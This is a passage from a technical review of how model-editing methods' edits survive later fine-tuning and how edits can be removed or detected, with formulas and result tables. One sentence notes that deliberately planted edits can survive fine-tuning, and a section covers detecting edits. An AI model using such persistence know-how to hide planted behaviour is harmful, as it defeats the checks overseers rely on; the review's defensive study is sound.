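If an edit is fitted separately to the keys from two wordings of a prompt, later training can move the key along the difference between them without weakening the edit. ROME's averaging over random contexts doesn't have this effect, because it imposes only one condition, on the average key.

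In the three-dimensional example, suppose the original key is (3, 1, 0.2) and a paraphrase produces (3, 1, 0.1). Among the edits that work for both keys, the one that disturbs ordinary text least has q ≈ (0.028, 0.917, 0). Moving the key by (0, 0, −0.1) removes 39% of the ordinary ROME edit's strength but has no effect on this edit.

The protection has two drawbacks. The new edit disturbs ordinary text about 4.7 times as much as the ROME edit, and it fades faster in the decay model, where fine-tuning erodes the edit matrix. At τ = 1 it retains 34% of its strength, compared with 85% for ROME. Paraphrases should therefore help most where key drift is the main problem. Training on them may also spread a fact over more of the model, an effect this one-layer example leaves out.

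The practical costs are writing the paraphrases, checking that they all express the same fact, and training for longer on each edit.

### Mixing edited facts into the fine-tuning data

A developer who controls the later training data can include the edited facts in it. Neither Wen and Zhang nor Cheng and colleagues tested this.

The decay model shows what to expect in one layer. Let a share p of the training keys be k*, with v* as the target, and let all other keys have targets that agree with the unedited layer. Minimising the average squared error gives

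Δ = r (C_f⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (λ + k*·C_f⁻¹k*), where λ = (1 − p) / p

Here C_f is the second-moment matrix of the other training keys. The expression is MEMIT's formula for a single fact, with λ set by the training mixture. Long training would therefore turn any edit of this fact into a MEMIT edit, whichever method made it.

For a typical key in GPT-J, k*·C_f⁻¹k* is about 16,384. The layer keeps 62% of the edit if one training key in 10,000 is k*, and 94% if one in 1,000 is. Keeping 100 facts at 62% would take about a tenth of the training text, because each fact needs one key in 10,000 and a ten-token statement contains the subject's last token only once.

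Real training may need much less, because an edit starts at full strength, most fine-tuning runs stop long before they reach this equilibrium, and other layers can learn the fact as well. Mixing also has an advantage that the one-layer model doesn't include. The loss depends on the final answer, so training can compensate for overwriting, key drift and changes in later layers together.

This makes mixing one of the more promising untested options. A sensible trial would vary the share of edited facts and word each fact in several ways, because O'Neill and colleagues found that repeating a single sentence could teach the model the sentence without making the fact usable.

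#### Restricting the later updates

Cheng and colleagues propose two other protections but test neither. The first adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss when activations in the edited layers change. The second projects the fine-tuning updates so that they do not interfere with the edit.

A projection has to protect the facts' keys, not only the read vectors. In the two-dimensional toy layer, the update with rows (0.2, 0) and (−0.4, 0) has no component along q = (0, 1), so it leaves the edit matrix alone. It still changes the output for k* = (1, 1) by (0.2, −0.4). If the columns of K are the keys of the edited facts and are linearly independent, the developer can replace each update F with

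F (I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ)

Projecting the edit's keys out of each later update keeps the layer's output for those keys unchanged. With Adam, the projection must come after the gradient is rescaled, because rescaling would reintroduce the removed directions. Any weight decay must be projected too.

Each fact uses at most one input direction. In Llama 2, 100 facts would use less than 1% of the layer's 11,008 directions, but 10,000 could use up to 91%, leaving the layer few directions in which to learn. The projection also doesn't address key drift, so it works best if the layers below are frozen.

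### Editors that may produce sturdier edits

A developer who cannot influence later training can still choose the editing method. Three alternatives to ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit look promising, but the evidence for each is limited.

#### Sharpness-aware editing

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, introduced CoRSA, which stores new facts in a LoRA adapter. It is one of the few editors that aim explicitly at surviving later updates. Let γ be the new answer's lead over the old one in log-probability, and let δ be a later change to the adapter's weights. Nguyen and colleagues show that the new answer stays ahead if

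γ > −g·δ + ½κ‖δ‖²

where g is the gradient of the lead and κ limits its curvature near the edit. If g·δ is zero, the edit survives any change shorter than √(2γ/κ). Doubling the lead or halving the curvature extends this limit by 41%.

CoRSA adds a DPO loss to increase the new answer's lead over the old one. It also uses sharpness-aware minimisation to reduce the curvature of the loss. Each step moves the adapter a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original position. When the gradients of the two training objectives conflict, CoRSA removes the conflicting parts. The method needs at least twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary LoRA training, and it requires the old answer for every fact.

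Nguyen and colleagues tested two kinds of later update. In the first, they trained an adapter on CounterFact and then on MQuAKE, a set of linked facts. In the second, they updated facts that change over time, such as who runs a company. The table shows how much earlier knowledge each method lost. F-Learning first suppresses the old fact and then learns the new one.

| Method | New dataset, Llama 3.1 8B | New dataset, Qwen3 4B | Changing facts, Llama 3.1 8B | Changing facts, Qwen3 4B |
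|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 35.7% | 20.7% | 55.3% | 53.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.9% | 34.2% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| F-Learning | 29.1% | 25.4% | 46.1% | 37.3% |
| CoRSA | 23.6% | 14.1% | 27.5% | 21.2% |

CoRSA lost the least in every setting. After the CounterFact and MQuAKE updates to Llama 3.1, old answers also returned less often with CoRSA (3.7% of cases) than with MEMIT (6.4%) or LoRA (11.5%).

These tests differ from fine-tuning on an unrelated task. They apparently used each method for the later updates as well as the first ones, so CoRSA's advantage could come partly from gentler later training. The stability condition also covers only changes to the adapter, not to the rest of the model. A direct test would install facts with each method, merge the adapters into the models, and then fine-tune all the models in the same ordinary way.

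#### MALMEN

MALMEN's edits survived real fine-tuning best, with 81.5% retained in Llama 3 8B, but this may be because the edits were in late layers rather than because of the method. Wen and Zhang chose those layers because editing worked better there. MALMEN also requires training a separate network, which is a lot of work for someone who only wants to correct a few facts.

Cheng and colleagues' results for MEND, a related method, don't settle whether learned editors generally make more durable edits, and they aren't a good basis for choosing an editor. After DoRA fine-tuning, the success of MEND's zsRE edits fell by 17.4 to 18.7 points in all eight combinations of model and number of edits. Such uniform falls are surprising because the starting scores ranged from 45% to 82%. MEND's CounterFact scores were below 1% even before fine-tuning, although unedited Llama 2 scored 20% by the same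 rule.

#### Localised fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2026) argues that fine-tuning has a bad reputation as an editing method because researchers have usually applied it one fact at a time. They trained on each fact until the model learned it, and later facts then interfered with earlier ones. The paper's method, LocFT-BF, trains selected weights in small batches and passes through the whole set of facts repeatedly. Each pass can repair damage from the previous one, much as mixing edited facts into later training data would.

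This change substantially improved editing, but LocFT-BF does not appear to have been tested under later fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from Wen and Zhang's simpler version, which trained one matrix on one fact and kept 63.4% of its edits in Llama 3. LocFT-BF could keep more if it trained on several paraphrases of each fact, since its training procedure already handles many examples at once.

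### Removing an edit

If someone saved the original weights, restoring them is the safest way to remove an edit. If the model has learned a useful task since then, subtracting the saved edit matrix keeps that training:

(W + Δ + F) − Δ = W + F

Subtracting the edit removes it exactly from the matrix, although F may differ slightly from what training would have produced without the edit. If a method edits several layers, the subtraction has to cover all of them. Removing an edit is harder when nobody has the original weights or a record of the edit.

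#### Fine-tuning the edited layers

Cheng and colleagues recommend fine-tuning only the edited layers to remove edits, but they based this advice on the misplaced all-layer scores. In Llama 2's own scores, fine-tuning all layers removed at least as many edits and gave a much higher task score (about 81% against 65%).

Neither approach removed the edits reliably. Unedited Llama 2 preferred the new answers in 20% of cases. After further training of only the edited layers, the edited model still preferred them in 66% of cases with 100 edits and 57.8% with 1,000. Fine-tuning on unrelated data doesn't prove that an edit is gone, because some deliberately planted edits survive it.

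#### Removing singular directions

Removing the strongest singular components requires no training and no knowledge of the edited fact. It works best for ROME, whose edits often lie in those components. Youssef and colleagues also measured how often the model still gave the edited answer, which is a separate question from whether the original answer returned:

| Model | Components removed | Original output restored | Edited answer still given |
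|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 87.1% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 15 | 93.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-J | 15 | 78.7% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 62.6% | 24.5% |

In Llama 3, about 13% of cases ended with neither the edited answer nor the original output. An output that differs from the original can still be close to it in meaning. In GPT-2 XL, for example, one reversal gave "footballer" instead of "soccer player". In Qwen2.5, a quarter of the edits remained, including one that attributed the BMW 5 Series to Nissan.

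Removing the edit seems to do little harm to the rest of the model. On six tests of language understanding and general knowledge, Llama 3 performed about as well after the reversal as before it. The reversal also brought the full set of next-token probabilities much closer to the original. In GPT-J, the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 11.6 to 0.2.

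Removing components can also help detect an edit. Youssef and colleagues removed from 0 to 15 components and counted how many different continuations the model gave for unrelated Wikipedia text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 (1.84 against 1.36), so a single count would be weak evidence of an edit in that model.

These experiments did not include fine-tuning between the edit and its removal. Later training may add strong components, and deleting those could damage what that training taught. The method is also impractical for AlphaEdit, since reversing its edits in Llama 3 required deleting more than 2,000 components.

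#### Removing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole components also destroys useful edits. Jiang and colleagues try to remove only selected facts. Their method needs the subject and relation of each unwanted edit, but not the original answer or the original weights:

1. Split the edited matrix into its strongest singular components and the rest.
2. Delete the strongest components in a temporary copy of the model, which then gives a rough estimate of the original answers.
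3. Attach an adjustable factor between 0 and 1 to every entry of the strongest singular vectors.
4. Train these factors until the selected facts produce answers like those of the temporary copy, with a penalty for changing the layer's output at tokens other than the subject's last one.

Small random changes to the facts' keys during training help the removal work for other wordings of the same facts. For edits that span several layers, the method starts with the highest edited layer and works down.

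With ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the selective method preserved the model's output for 74% of the edits that were supposed to stay. Deleting the strongest components preserved only 21%, and re-editing the model preserved 85%. Jiang and colleagues expect selective removal to work only for a moderate number of edits, because many edits would overlap in the same components.

Re-editing is therefore worth trying first when the old answer is known. If the key and C are unchanged, a ROME edit back to the exact old value cancels the first edit completely, because the read vector is the same and the new residual is −r, which makes the new edit matrix −Δ. In practice, the search finds a value that produces the old answer but may differ from the original value, and a small change to the matrix remains.

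### Which option to try first

| Situation | First choice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controls the order of the steps | Fine-tune first, then edit and retest the task | Untested, but no later training can harm the edit |
| Fine-tuning has already finished | Test every edit and repair the failures | Untested for repeated repairs |
| The edits are in early layers and fine-tuning comes next | Freeze everything up to the last edited layer | Worked for single edits in GPT-2 XL |
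| Other people will fine-tune the model | Train each edit on many paraphrases | Positive results from Wen and Zhang |
| Most layers must train, and there are few edits | Mix the edited facts into the training data | Untested |
| Someone saved the original weights or the edit matrix | Restore the weights or subtract the edit | Exact for the edited matrix |
| All edits must go, and they came from ROME | Remove the strongest singular components | Restored 63% to 95% of original outputs, depending on the model |
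| Only some known edits must go | Re-edit those facts, or shrink their components selectively | Preserved 85% and 74% of the other edits in GPT-2 XL |
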